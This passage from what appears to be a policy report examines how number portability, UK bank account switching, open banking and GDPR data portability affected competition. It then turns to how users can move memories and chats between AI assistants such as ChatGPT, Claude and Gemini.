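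Uruguayan prices fell despite the new contracts. By March 2023, a little over a year after portability began, the average monthly price of a contract was down by almost 16%, according to figures the country's regulator published on gub.uy (2023). Data allowances more than tripled, so the price per gigabyte fell by almost 80%. By the end of 2024 contract prices were down by almost 26%, according to El Observador's *Portabilidad numérica*. But these figures only compare plans advertised on the three operators' websites before and after portability, according to gub.uy's *Portabilidad numérica* (2025). Data might have become cheaper anyway. Gandelman and colleagues also compared countries around the world and found data prices 42% to 50% lower with portability. Other differences between the countries probably explain part of that gap, which is much larger than the effects in other studies.

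When switching became easier in Peru, operators tried to hold on to customers by offering very cheap calls within their own networks. Oré Mónago notes that this may have made it more valuable to be on the same network as friends and family. A customer who switched without them would keep her number but lose the cheap calls to them. Ale found that operators in Chile also responded mainly by cutting the price of plans for calls within their own networks, and by offering discounted phones.

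These offers benefited customers who stayed, so a regulator may hesitate to ban them. An AI company that had to release its users' memories could respond similarly, with discounts for annual subscriptions or features that work only between its own customers' agents.

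## Did account switching services and open banking get bank customers to move?

A bank account is harder to move than a phone number, because employers, landlords and electricity companies all hold its details and need the new ones. Britain has tried two remedies. Since 2013, its banks have run a service that moves a customer's whole account to another bank. Since 2018, open banking has let customers share their account data with other firms. The European Union and Australia have schemes similar to open banking. The switching service works well, but only about one adult in fifty used it in 2025. Open banking has many more users, but they can use it without leaving their bank.

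### A switch in seven working days

Before 2013, changing banks in Britain took around 18 days and needed action from several parties besides the customer. In 2011, a government-appointed commission found that 55% of people expected switching to be a lot of hassle. The Current Account Switch Service replaced this process in September 2013. It covered more than 99% of the market, and the banks spent an estimated £750 million on it, according to *Making current account switching easier* (2015), a report by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how banks treat their customers.

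The customer opens an account at the new bank and agrees on a date for the switch. Over seven working days, the new bank sets up her regular outgoing payments, such as rent and bills, and arranges for her salary and other incoming payments to go to the new account. On the agreed date it transfers her balance, and the old account closes. If someone later pays into the old account, the service redirects the money and sends the payer her new details. Redirection lasted 13 months at first and now lasts 36. If anything goes wrong, the new bank refunds any resulting interest or charges.

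The new bank runs the switch because it wants the customer and so has a reason to finish the job properly. The customer doesn't have to deal with the old bank at all. This is an advantage over exporting an AI assistant's memory, where the user has to rely on the company she is leaving.

The service has been reliable. In its first year, 99% of switches finished on time and 89% had no errors. The financial ombudsman received only 249 complaints about switching in 2014. Between April and June 2026, 99.3% of switches finished within seven working days and 92% of users were satisfied (Current Account Switch Service, 2026).

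Subscriptions charged to a debit card don't move with the account, so the customer has to update each one. Overdrafts don't move either. The FCA heard that some banks started the switch before deciding whether to grant an overdraft, and nobody could stop a switch once it had begun. The service's operator has since had to work with banks on giving customers a firm answer before the switch starts.

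Switching also didn't transfer what the old bank knew about the customer. *Retail banking market investigation* (2016), by Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), noted that a new bank might offer a customer a smaller overdraft because it couldn't see her past transactions. The CMA therefore made banks give customers a transaction history when they close an account, and for five years afterward. In 2026 four large banks asked the CMA to drop this rule, partly because customers can now see their transactions online. The FCA warned that dropping it might deter people from switching. In its *Strategic review of markets remedies* (2026), the CMA provisionally decided to keep the rule, and found that asking for the records under data protection law would not be a good enough substitute.

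### More than a decade of switching figures

The number of switches showed no lasting rise for almost ten years. The annual totals below come from Retail Banker International's *2023 represents a record year for UK 7 day current account switching*, Finextra's *More than 1 million Brits switched bank account in 2014* (2015), FF News, and *Eight million switches* (2022), a study by Pay.UK, which runs the service.

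| Period | Switches (millions) |
|---|---|
| 2012, under the old process | 1.20 |
| 2013, when the service opened in September | 1.03 |
| 2014 | 1.16 |
| 2015 | 1.03 |
| 2016 | 1.01 |
| 2017 | 0.93 |
| 2018 | 0.93 |
| 2019 | 0.98 |
| 2020 | 0.69 |
| 2021 | 0.78 |
| 2022 | 0.99 |
| 2023 | 1.46 |
| 2024 | 1.19 |
| 2025 | 1.05 |
| October 2025 to September 2026 | 1.37 |

The banks' trade body announced that switching had risen by 22% in the service's first year, but the previous year had been weak, apparently because some customers were waiting for the new service. By January 2015 the annual total was only 2% above its peak under the old process, in November 2012. Customers moving between Lloyds and TSB, which Lloyds had just spun off as a separate bank, also added to the first year's count. The earlier figures are an unreliable baseline too, because they left out people who moved their payments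 by hand, and part of their growth came from banks putting more transfers through the electronic system.

Switches through the service equalled 2.1% of customers in 2015 and 1.4% in 2020, when about a fifth of households changed energy supplier. The share was just under 2.1% in 2025, according to Retail Banker International. Over the past year, switches rose to about 2.7% of the 51 million adults with a current account. The service counted 350,114 switches in the last quarter of 2025 and 608,528 in the first half of 2026. Pay.UK reported another 411,384 between July and September in *Current Account Switch Service records highest quarter of switching since 2023* (2026).

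Surveys give a higher switching rate than the switching service's own totals. The CMA put the annual rate for personal accounts at about 3% in 2016 and about 6% in late 2025, while the rate for small businesses fell from about 4% to about 3%. Surveys can count people who open a new account and move their payments themselves. Some banks told the FCA in 2015 that half of all switches happened this way, though the FCA's own consumer survey suggested between 16% and 31%. Even if half of switches bypassed the service, its totals would imply a 2025 rate of only about 4%, so the two measures must differ in other ways too. Personal switching may well have grown since 2016, but the service's totals don't show that the service caused the growth.

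The CMA still considers switching low. Pay.UK, Barclays and Lloyds asked the CMA to release the switching service from formal obligations, such as the 36 months of redirection. In August 2026 the CMA provisionally refused, partly because no other rule would replace those obligations.

### Were customers happy or stuck?

The CMA looked at prices and quality as well as switching, and found that good treatment by banks did not explain why so few customers left, though the theory of switching costs allows for that possibility. A substantial share of customers were paying above-average prices for below-average service, and banks whose customers had stayed longer charged more on average. The four largest banks in Great Britain still had over 70% of main accounts and, leaving out mergers, had lost less than 5% of the market since 2005.

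The CMA estimated that about 90% of customers with ordinary accounts could save money by switching to a cheaper one. The average saving was around £92 a year for those who moved to one of the five cheapest accounts for their pattern of use. The estimate considers each customer's switch separately, since banks would presumably change their prices if everybody moved, and it leaves out differences in service. Yet over three quarters of customers had neither switched nor looked around for another account in the past year, and more than a third had been with the same bank for over 20 years.

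The CMA gave several reasons for this. Current accounts have no end date, so customers aren't prompted to reconsider them the way a renewal notice prompts them to reconsider their car insurance. Most people were satisfied with their bank, and many thought all banks were much the same. More than half paid no direct charges in the three months the CMA studied. Instead, they went without interest on their balance, which is easy to overlook. To find a better account, customers had to understand complicated charges and rewards and know in detail how they used their own account.

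Even with the guarantee, over half of customers thought switching was a hassle, and over 40% feared that something might go wrong. But the FCA had found that inertia was the main obstacle for people who hadn't recently switched, followed by the work of opening and switching accounts. Many had never considered moving.

Lack of awareness probably wasn't the main reason few people used the service. The industry's own surveys found that 69% knew about it at the end of 2014 and 75% in mid-2026, though the FCA's survey found only 41% in early 2015. If the industry's figures are roughly right, most adults knew about the service throughout a decade of low use.

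Further improvements to the switching process were unlikely to get many more customers to move. When the FCA asked customers about cutting the transfer time from seven days to five, hardly anyone became more interested in switching, although faster transfers of phone numbers do seem to have helped people change phone companies. Bank customers cared more about avoiding errors and knowing the exact date of the switch.

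The FCA also considered letting people keep their account numbers when they switched banks, the closest equivalent to phone number portability. A significant minority of customers said this would make them more likely to switch. Banks could have routed payments through a shared database, or a central organization could have run the basic systems for all of them. Both options would have cost money, and the central organization might have had little reason to innovate. Keeping the same number also wouldn't have given uninterested customers a reason to move.

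### The people with the most to gain

Overdraft users had the strongest financial reason to leave. Customers who were overdrawn for 8 to 14 days a month could save about £180 a year. Those who overdrew only without the bank's agreement, and did so for at least eight days a month, could save at least £540. These savings depend on the new bank offering the same overdraft, which it might not. Yet the heaviest users of unarranged overdrafts were the least likely of all customers to switch.

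More than a third of overdraft users didn't know they had been overdrawn, and about half of those with unarranged overdrafts didn't believe they had been. The customers who did switch or search tended to have higher incomes, larger balances and more education. Banks competed for these customers with cash and interest payments, and did much less to offer cheaper overdrafts.

In the end the FCA regulated overdraft prices directly. Banks must now charge a simple annual interest rate with no extra fees, and can't charge more for an unarranged overdraft than for an arranged one. These rules protect customers who never look at their statements.

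### What gets people to move

Customers who leave their bank have often had a bad experience. In a survey cited by the FCA, the most common reasons for leaving included high charges (16%), unhelpful staff (12%) and poor advice (10%). Customers also left because of bank errors and branch closures.

Cash also persuades customers to switch. Pay.UK's study concludes that rewards are the main influence on switching. HSBC gained a net 33,000 customers in a quarter when it offered new customers £175, and Lloyds gained 29,000 in a quarter when it offered £100. When banks withdrew such offers at the start of the pandemic, switching fell by about 30%, though lockdowns and worries about money must have contributed. In a 2019 scheme that offered small businesses incentives to move, 10% of eligible customers switched when approached, compared with about 2% normally.

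The FCA noticed more cash offers for new customers around the time the switching service opened, which doesn't fit the theory that easier switching makes introductory offers less generous. One explanation is that customers still had little inclination to switch even after the service removed the paperwork, so banks had to offer money to get their attention. Otherwise, the FCA found that the service had only a limited effect on how banks behaved, whether they were gaining or losing customers. However, it was looking only about 18 months after the launch, and banks take a long time to develop new accounts.

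Switching has brought customers to newer banks and to some older ones. Banks that operate mainly through apps, such as Monzo and Starling, received 3% of switchers in 2017 and about 25% by 2021. But in the first quarter of 2026, Nationwide (58,448) and Lloyds (24,349) had the largest net gains, ahead of Monzo (21,894). Switching figures leave out much of the newer banks' growth, because many people open a second account and keep the first. About a third of customers use more than one bank.

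### Sharing the data and keeping the account

Britain's first attempt to give customers their banking data was a program called Midata. It let customers download a file of their past transactions from their bank's website and upload it to a comparison site, which worked out the cheapest account for them. The CMA found that Midata was not straightforward to use and that very few people used it. AI companies that offer memory as a downloadable file may have the same problems.

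The CMA made open banking central to its reforms in 2016. It ordered the nine largest providers of current accounts to build a common application programming interface (API), a set of standard requests that one company's software can send to another's. With a common API, a small company can offer an app that reads balances at all nine without having to build and maintain a separate connection to each.

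Suppose a customer wants a budgeting app to see her spending. The app sends her to her bank, where she logs in and approves access to particular accounts. The bank then gives the app a digital key that works only for what she approved, and she can cancel it later. Many apps used to ask for customers' bank passwords instead, log in as the customer, and copy whatever was on the screen. That gave the apps access to everything in the account, and the bank couldn't easily tell their logins from a thief's.

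Companies also need a regulator's permission to use the system. In Britain, the FCA authorizes or registers them. This protects customers who can't judge a company's security for themselves, and it means a bank can't turn away a competitor simply by calling it unsafe. But the checks take time and money, which is hardest on the small companies the policy is supposed to help.

The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, which took effect in 2018, gives licensed companies a similar right of access to payment accounts. It covers every bank that offers such accounts online, but it did not set a single technical standard, so companies had to deal with interfaces that varied from bank to bank or pay an intermediary to do so.

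Australia's Consumer Data Right is broader. It began with the four biggest banks in 2020 and expanded to energy companies in 2022, and the government can extend it to other industries. A company that wants to receive data normally needs accreditation from the competition regulator, which checks its security, its insurance and the fitness of its managers. Consent must be specific, and an individual consumer's consent lasts at most 12 months.

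All three schemes provide continuing access, so they are closer to interoperability than to a one-off export. The customer decides who receives the data, regulators decide which companies may request it, and the bank must provide it.

### Who pays for access?

American banks have fought over this question. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, gives consumers a right to their financial data but leaves the details to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). In October 2024 the CFPB finalized a rule requiring banks to share customers' data, without charge, with companies the customers authorized. The largest banks were to comply first, in April 2026.

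Banking groups sued immediately. In 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB first asked the court to strike down its own rule, then decided to rewrite it and asked for comments on whether banks should be able to charge for data. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the existing rule while it reconsidered. JPMorgan Chase, the country's largest bank, had meanwhile told the companies that connect apps to bank accounts that it would charge them for data. In September 2025 Plaid, one of the biggest of these companies, agreed to pay.

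Banks argue that they bear the cost of building and protecting these connections while other companies make money from them. Financial technology companies answer that banks could use fees to get rid of competitors. Suppose an app earns $1 a month from each user and looks up each user's balance every day. If the bank charges 1 cent per lookup, the app pays about 30 cents a month per user and can stay in business. At 4 cents, it pays about $1.20 and has to close or look up balances less often. If the app closes, the bank collects no fee but may still gain, because the app was competing for its customers.

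A fee limited to the cost of answering each request would meet the banks' main objection without giving them this power. Regulators would then have to work out what a request costs, which is harder than banning fees. The same problem would arise if an AI company had to give a rival's agent ongoing access to a user's memory.

### Use, costs and new competitors

Open Banking Limited, which maintains the British standard, reported more than 15 million users in July 2025. The switching service had completed 12.9 million switches in total by mid-2026. The comparison somewhat favours open banking, because a person who uses two apps can be counted twice and many people use it only to pay a bill directly from their account. Even so, open banking is clearly a mainstream service in Britain.

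Australia has had far less success. A 2024 review commissioned by the Australian Banking Association found that only 0.31% of bank customers were actively sharing data at the end of 2023, after the industry had spent about A$1.5 billion on the system. Banks paid for both the system and the review, so they had an interest in stressing the expense. But a separate review for the Australian Treasury also found that compliance costs were well above the government's early estimates. Higher use in Britain suggests that low use isn't inevitable, though the British scheme included payments from the start and Australia's covered only data.

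Access to customer data does appear to encourage new companies. *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina, Bahaj, Buchak and colleagues, 2024) found that 49 countries had adopted open banking policies, and that venture capital investment in financial technology companies rose after adoption. But governments with a promising local industry may have acted first, so the policies may not explain the whole increase.

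The researchers also found, using detailed British data, that consumers used open banking to get financial advice and credit, and that small businesses formed new relationships with financial technology lenders. They then built a model of the market to estimate who gains overall. In the model, when customers share data to get advice, everyone benefits from better products and more competition.

In credit, a lender that can see a reliable borrower's transactions can offer her a lower rate. But once reliable borrowers share their data, the lender may assume that people who refuse have something to hide. Someone who is expensive to lend to, or who simply values her privacy, can then end up paying more than before, even though she is still legally free to refuse. In the model, these losses offset part of the benefit.

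Open banking removes one of the obstacles the CMA described in 2016, because other lenders can now see a reliable borrower's history, which only her own bank used to have. She can take a cheaper loan elsewhere and leave her salary, bills and savings where they are. Her bank keeps her as a customer but loses the interest on the loan, which gives it a reason to lend on better terms.

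## What has the legal right to data portability achieved?

Unlike number portability and open banking, which each applied to a single industry, Article 20 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, covers companies as different as social networks, shops and AI assistants. Since May 2018, it has given people the right to take their personal data from one company and give it to another. Many companies now let users download their data, but few services can import a competitor's file, and few people seem to use the right to change provider. There is little evidence that it has made markets more competitive.

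### What a person can ask for

Suppose a woman wants to leave a music streaming service. Article 20 covers personal data about her that she "provided" to the service, which clearly includes her name and playlists. Guidelines from the EU's data protection regulators also include data the service gathered as she used it. The Dutch and Slovenian regulators apply this to the songs she has played, according to *Data portability in the EU*, an IAPP article based on a 2022 survey of lawyers in all 27 EU countries. The guidelines exclude whatever the service has inferred about her, which could be a serious gap for AI memory. They aren't binding, and the IAPP article argues for a narrower meaning of "provided".

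The service must also process the data automatically, either with her consent or under a contract with her. A streaming subscription is a contract, so she qualifies. She could not use Article 20 to get records that a company keeps only because another law requires it to.

The company normally has a month to respond, or three if the request is complicated, and usually can't charge. It has to provide the data in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format". The law doesn't name any formats, but the British regulator suggests CSV, JSON and XML, according to *The Right to Data Portability in Practice* (Wong and Henderson, 2019). A CSV file of songs has a labeled column for the title and another for the date, so a program can find both. A screenshot of the same list wouldn't qualify, because a program can't easily extract the text.

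She can then give the file to another service, and the old one must not hinder her. She can also ask the old service to send the data directly, but only "where technically feasible". The law doesn't require companies to make their systems compatible, and Article 20 doesn't require the new service to accept the data.

Courts have had few chances to decide how much help a company must give. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola asked an Amsterdam court for their data as a CSV file or through an API, the kind of software connection that open banking uses. The court held that "machine-readable" doesn't necessarily require either, and the drivers appealed.

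The right provides only a copy, so the old service keeps the original unless the customer separately asks for deletion. Using the right also must not harm the rights of others, which makes it awkward to export a group chat or a photo album with other people in it.

### What companies sent back

Wong and Henderson began testing the right on the day it took effect. They emailed 230 organizations that held data about Wong, including publishers, software companies, clothing shops and charities, and waited three months. They counted 172 requests (75%) as completed, but 32 of those organizations replied that they had nothing beyond an email address and correspondence, so only about 140 sent any data. Another 33 organizations never answered. Half of the completed requests took more than 19 days.

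Some replies were of little use for switching providers. A bank sent scans of printed tables, and a beauty company sent scans of screenshots. One organization included other people's personal data by mistake. But the law was only weeks old, and four organizations said they had never received such a request before.

Two years later, companies responded faster but were no more likely to send an export. For *Data Portability between Online Services* (2021), Syrmoudis, Mager and colleagues sent requests to 182 services between January and September 2020. The sample combined popular websites in Germany with smaller services where the researchers had accounts. Of the 182 services, 135 (74%) sent an export on time, and half of these took four days or less. But only 69 used a suitable format, and 101 included everything the researchers had knowingly supplied. Just 52 of the 182 (29%) sent a complete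 export on time in a suitable format.

That last figure is somewhat harsh, because the researchers counted all formats whose status was unclear, including Excel, as failures. Still, companies had little to fear from breaking the rules. In November 2020, a public tracker of GDPR fines listed none against an online service for breaching Article 20. Regulators may have become stricter since then, but *Setting the Course but Forgetting to Steer* (2026), which tested how Instagram, TikTok and YouTube give users access to their data, still calls for stronger enforcement.

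Syrmoudis and colleagues also looked for ways to import data by checking the menus and help pages of 190 services and searching the web for instructions. None of the services offered a way to import a file that another company had produced under Article 20. Some accepted other kinds of file, but 146 (77%) had no import function, and only 13 could import data for all their main functions. *SoK* (2023), a wider review of research on privacy laws, likewise reports that about a quarter of services have an import option.

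### Making sense of an export

People who receive their data often struggle to learn much from it. For *Data Subjects' Reactions to Exercising Their Right of Access* (2024), Borem, Pan and colleagues asked 33 people from several countries to download their data from Amazon, Facebook, Google, Spotify or Uber. Participants wrote down what they hoped to learn, then explored the files with a tool the researchers had built because most people can't easily read the original formats.

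The 33 participants received 801 files, and a typical Amazon export used 424 different labels for its data. Participants could usually find out whether a company had recorded something, such as their location, but did much worse with questions that required adding up records. Five people asked for totals, such as the hours they had spent on Facebook, and none got an answer. The sample was small and mostly young, and the participants were satisfying their curiosity rather than trying to switch providers.

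Someone switching services may not need to understand the file if the new service's software can read it. Writing that software requires documentation, a description of what each label stands for and how the parts fit together. Nicholas (2020), in *The New Portability*, checked the download tools of Facebook, Google, iCloud, Instagram, Snapchat, Spotify and Twitter and found no documentation for any of them. *A Visualization Interface to Improve the Transparency of Collected Personal Data* (2020) reports nearly the same result but found documentation for Twitter's files. Without documentation, a rival's engineers have to guess, and they can't tell whether something is missing or whether the format has changed.

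### How many people use it?

The GDPR doesn't require companies to publish how many portability requests they receive, so most of what is known comes from surveys. The largest is Eurobarometer's *The General Data Protection Regulation* (2019), based on interviews with 27,524 people across the EU in March 2019. Half had heard of the right to move their data between providers, and 13% said they had used it.

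If the 13% figure is right, tens of millions of people used Article 20 in its first ten months. That is hard to believe because so few services could import anything. The survey question was about moving "your data from one provider to another", and some respondents may have counted copying contacts to a new phone or keeping a phone number.

Other evidence suggests much lower use. Bidt's *Data Portability* describes a German survey of 246 people in November 2019, in which fewer than a third had heard of the right, although 89% knew they could have data erased. The participants were mostly young and highly educated, so awareness among Germans generally could well have been lower. In a 2022 IAPP survey of lawyers, most reported no court cases or enforcement about portability in their country. People can use a right without going to court, but the older right to see one's data has produced a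 large body of case law.

People also download their data for reasons other than leaving a provider. Of Borem and colleagues' 33 participants, 12 had done so before the study, nine out of curiosity and three because they needed to, for instance for work. Researchers also ask people to donate their exports to help investigate platforms, as in the audits of ChatGPT's memory. An export can therefore help outsiders hold a company to account even if no competitor can use it.

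Few people use the right, even though some want to change provider. In a second German survey from the same project, more than 10% of users of services such as social networks and cloud storage said they wanted to switch but hadn't. Privacy worries and a lack of trust in their provider were among their main reasons for wanting to leave. Two thirds of respondents were afraid of losing data, which portability could help with. But some also didn't know of a comparable service, which a better export wouldn't have solved.

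### Newcomers or established companies?

Economists' models, three of which Syrmoudis and colleagues summarize, disagree about who gains from data portability. In Wohlfarth's model, newcomers gain most, because customers bring data that only the established company used to have. But services also collect more data in this model, because a newcomer now needs more of it to offer competitive quality.

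In Krämer and Stüdlein's model, companies choose both their prices and how much user data they disclose. Portability makes the newcomer a stronger competitor, so the established company has to lower its price, while the newcomer can raise its own. Customers of the established company and those who switch both gain. The newcomer's existing customers lose because they pay more for a service that is still worse than the established company's.

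Lam and Liu argue that portability can strengthen the established company. People who believe they can take their data back later may share more of it now. The company can use the extra data to improve and personalize its service, which then becomes harder to leave.

Suppose, for example, that each fact a user shares with an AI assistant makes it worth $1 a year more to her. Of that dollar, 60 cents comes from the fact itself, which she could export, and 40 cents from the company's analysis of it, which she couldn't. The table shows what she would lose each year by moving to an equally good rival that has no information about her.

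| | Facts shared | Yearly loss from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| No portability | 10 | $10 |
| Portability, same sharing | 10 | $4 |
| Portability, more sharing | 30 | $12 |

If the right to export doesn't change what she shares, leaving costs her $4 instead of $10. If it reassures her enough to share 30 facts, leaving costs her $12, more than it would have with no right at all. The break-even point is 25 facts. In general, if a fraction *k* of the value can't move, portability makes leaving costlier once people share more than 1/*k* times as much as before.

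She isn't necessarily worse off, because her assistant is also worth $30 more to her instead of $10. But if she later stops trusting the company, it will know three times as much about her. The effect depends on people knowing about the right and believing in it, so it was probably weak in the first years of Article 20.

There is little evidence on which model is closest to the truth. The compliance tests measured what companies handed over, and can't show whether prices, quality or market shares changed. In 2020, Nicholas described portability as "experimentally untested" as a way to increase competition among technology companies. Its effect is also hard to study because, unlike mobile number portability, Article 20 took effect throughout the EU on one day, so economists can't compare early and late adopters within the EU. It also came with new rules on consent, access and deletion, so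 even if competition had clearly changed after May 2018, it would be difficult to say how much portability contributed.

Syrmoudis and colleagues found that more popular services exported more kinds of data and also offered more ways to import data. At least in the short run, this counts against the prediction that newcomers have the most to gain and so should be the keenest to import data, while established companies should export as little as the law allows.

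### Exports that rivals can't use

Nicholas's argument helps to explain this. When the programmer Brad Fitzpatrick popularized data portability in 2007, there were many social networks, and people were tired of re-entering their friends on each one. A network that let users take their data out could expect other users to bring theirs in. Once a few companies held most of the users, they could expect far more data to leave than to arrive. So even if they were willing to provide exports, they had no incentive to make them useful to a serious competitor.

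When Nicholas examined Facebook's export of events, for example, the file gave the name of each event a user had attended and its start and end times. Suppose a new events site receives files from two people who each went to an event called "birthday" at 7 p.m. on January 10. The site can't determine whether they were at the same party, so it can't rebuild the guest list or the comments. Facebook has an internal identifier for each event that would show whether the two were the same, but the export left it out.

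So a large export isn't necessarily useful. Syrmoudis and colleagues suggest that popular services could export a lot of data at little risk because users had almost nowhere to take it, and expect them to export less if direct transfers ever become common. They also suggest that smaller services may export less simply because they collect less data.

Nicholas proposed to the US Federal Trade Commission that companies document their exports, include identifiers, send data directly to another service when a user asks, and let groups move together. Under the last proposal, four friends could agree to move their shared conversation to a new messaging app, so no one would have to leave the others behind or export their words without permission. Companies already have internal documentation and identifiers, so the first two should be fairly easy to provide. Moving a group is harder because everyone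 has to agree.

Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data Portability Revisited* that portability law still mainly serves the companies that hold the data, and that people should be able to gather their data in a secure place they control.

### Why the new provider matters

Even with better exports, users would need another service that can import them. When people change banks or phone companies, the new company handles most of the switch. Under Article 20, the user has to request a file, wait for it, and find a service that will accept it. If none will, she has a backup of her old account but has to start again with a new provider.

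Importing data from a competitor may cost a company more than it brings in. Suppose it costs $100,000 a year to build an importer for one competitor's files and keep up with changes to their format, and each customer who uses it brings in $20 a year. The company needs 5,000 such customers to break even. A small company may not expect that many, especially when few people know they can export their data and have little reason to find out while no other service will import it.

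Financial services were the most likely to offer full import functions in the 2020 test, very likely because a separate EU law requires banks to help customers switch. Yet more than 90% of these services failed to comply fully with Article 20, mainly because of their file formats. Fitness services also tended to accept imports, apparently because they wanted the data. Syrmoudis and colleagues knew of no law requiring them to. Map services offered no way to import data.

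Companies can also connect their services directly when it suits them. In the same test, 45% of services could import some data from another company's account, usually through a Facebook or Google login button. The technology works well, but it gives users no right to a complete transfer because the company that holds the account decides what to share.

### Can the industry build it?

Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter founded the Data Transfer Project in 2018 to make direct transfers between services practical, and Apple joined later. Each company writes an adapter, software that translates between its own format and a shared one. When a user moves photos, the old service's adapter converts them into the shared format, and the new service's adapter converts them into its own. The user doesn't have to download anything. With a shared format, 20 services need only 20 adapters instead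 of a separate link for each of the 190 pairs.

The Data Transfer Initiative now runs the project and argues that companies can solve the remaining problems by cooperating. In *A turning point for AI portability*, the Initiative doubts that technical feasibility is still a plausible excuse for not offering direct transfers. It has worked with the AI company Inflection to publish a shared format for chatbot conversations. It is also testing a registry that vets companies before they receive people's data, so that exporters don't have to judge every recipient themselves. *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability* (Borem and Dusseault, 2026) also names lack of trust between services as a major barrier, along with poor usability and incompatible systems. Dusseault is the Initiative's chief technology officer.

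The Initiative has shown that direct transfers can work, but not that companies will offer them widely. It says that direct transfers remain a work in progress "with few exceptions", eight years after Article 20 took effect. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) also describes adoption as limited. A shared format makes an adapter cheaper to build, but a company that expects to lose more users than it gains still has little reason to build a good one. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) notes that the EU has begun to add stronger portability rights in some fields, such as health data and platform work.

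Data portability may be more promising for AI assistants than it was for social networks in 2018. Several large companies are competing for users, so most of them could gain from imports, as social networks could in 2007. Users can also change assistants without persuading their friends to switch too. The Initiative says AI tools make it easier for developers to try new uses of exported data, and points to a free program from Fabric that turns ChatGPT and Instagram archives into material an agent can use. Anthropic has started experimenting with memory transfers without waiting for a law to require them.

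## What can a user move from one assistant to another today?

Someone leaving ChatGPT in December 2026 can export her conversations and get a written list of much of what it remembers about her. Whether she can use them elsewhere depends on which assistant she moves to and where she lives. Anthropic and Google introduced import tools in March 2026, and Meta has since added one. With Anthropic's and Google's tools, the user has to transfer the data herself, by copying and pasting text or by downloading a file and uploading it. Android Authority reported when Google's tool came out that Gemini doesn't connect directly to other chatbots.

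### What each company offers

| Assistant | What a user can take out | What it accepts from a rival |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A ZIP file of chats and other account data | No import tool, but a user can upload a chat file for reference in one conversation |
| Claude | Its memory as text, and a file of chats | A pasted summary |
| Gemini | A download of chats | A pasted summary or a ZIP file of chats |
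| Meta AI | Data sent to another company through an API | Chat files |

*How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) is the source for the entry on Meta's imports, and Fabric's *Context portability needs unusual partnerships* is the source for the entry on its exports. Fabric receives exported data from Meta and sells services built on it, so it knows the system well but has a reason to praise it.

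Tech and Social Cohesion's guide reports that most major chatbots let people download their conversations. It names import tools at Google, Meta and Anthropic but none at Microsoft, which is only weak evidence that Microsoft's Copilot lacks one. Either way, a Copilot user can ask it to write down what it remembers, then paste the answer elsewhere.

What a user can move also depends on the type of account. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, people on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans can request an export from their settings, while those on Business, Enterprise and Healthcare plans have to ask whoever runs their workspace. At universities, exports are off until an administrator turns them on, as OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace* explains. Claude accepts pasted summaries on every plan, including the free one. Google offers its import tools only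 to adults with personal accounts.

Google also left out much of Europe. In April 2026 its tools still excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, though they had reached the Arab world a day after the announcement, according to Google's *Make the switch* (2026). Europeans, who have had a legal right to take their data out since 2018, couldn't bring it into Gemini. The original announcement, Sanglaji's *Make the switch* (2026), described the tools as "not yet available" there, so Google may mean to extend them.

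### A translator asks ChatGPT to describe her

Suppose a freelance translator in Toronto has used ChatGPT for two years to translate German contracts into English. ChatGPT has learned who her clients are and what tone each prefers. Over hundreds of chats, she has settled how to translate about 300 legal terms. One client, for example, wants *Auftraggeber* translated as "client", never "customer". She has also mentioned that she picks up her daughter from school at three, and has connected ChatGPT to her Gmail.

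A user moving from ChatGPT to Claude copies a prompt from Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* and pastes it into ChatGPT to request every stored memory and anything else it has learned from past conversations, including the user's instructions, personal details, projects, tools and corrections. The prompt includes instructions to keep the user's own words where possible, leave nothing out, and confirm at the end whether the list is complete. The user then pastes the answer into Claude, which extracts what it identifies as key information and stores it as separate entries that the user can review afterward.

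Two models have now edited her history. ChatGPT could list only what its memory system gave it, and OpenAI says this memory does not keep every detail of every conversation. ChatGPT would probably write that she translates contracts and keeps a glossary, perhaps with a few example terms, but it is unlikely to list all 300. Its statement that the list is complete is weak evidence, because the model generates it from the same partial material.

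Claude then selects what to keep. Anthropic calls memory imports experimental and warns that Claude may not always take in what the user pastes. It also says Claude's memory focuses on work, so personal details unrelated to work may be lost. The clients' preferences should transfer, but the school run, which is why she never takes calls at three, might not.

Google's version works much the same way, except that Gemini puts the pasted text into a new chat and draws on it in later ones. The mock-up Google published at the launch shows a block of text that describes itself as "a durable synthesis" of one person's memories. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, objects that such a log holds "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". The log is also hard for the translator to check. She can tell if an entry is wrong, but she would have to go back through two years of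 chats to find out what is missing.

*Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* (Shanklin, 2026), a guide to this copy-and-paste method, therefore overstates in its title what the method can do. But pasting a summary takes minutes, and the text is short enough for the user to read, correct and cut before the new company sees it. How well another model can use the summary, and whether a user who distrusts the old assistant should believe it, are separate questions.

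### She takes her chats as well

If she chooses Gemini, she can also bring the conversations themselves. She requests an export in ChatGPT's settings and may wait up to seven days for a download link, which works for 24 hours. The ZIP file contains her conversations in JSON, a format that other programs can read. Gemini accepts up to five files a day, each up to 5 gigabytes, and may take a day to process one. If something interrupts the import, only some of her chats may appear, and she has to delete them and start again.

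Once the import finishes, her old conversations appear among her Gemini chats with a special icon. She can search them and continue any of them. The table shows how well each method would probably work for her, based on what the companies say about their tools.

| What she had in ChatGPT | Summary pasted into Claude | Chats uploaded to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Clients and preferred tone | Arrives, reworded | Arrives wherever she mentioned it in a chat |
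| 300 decisions about terms | Mostly lost | Arrives in her own words |
| The school run | May be dropped | Arrives |
| The profile ChatGPT composed in the background | Arrives in part, as ChatGPT describes it | Probably lost |
| Facts from chats she deleted | May survive as saved memories | Lost |
| Access to Gmail, and its permissions | Lost | Lost |

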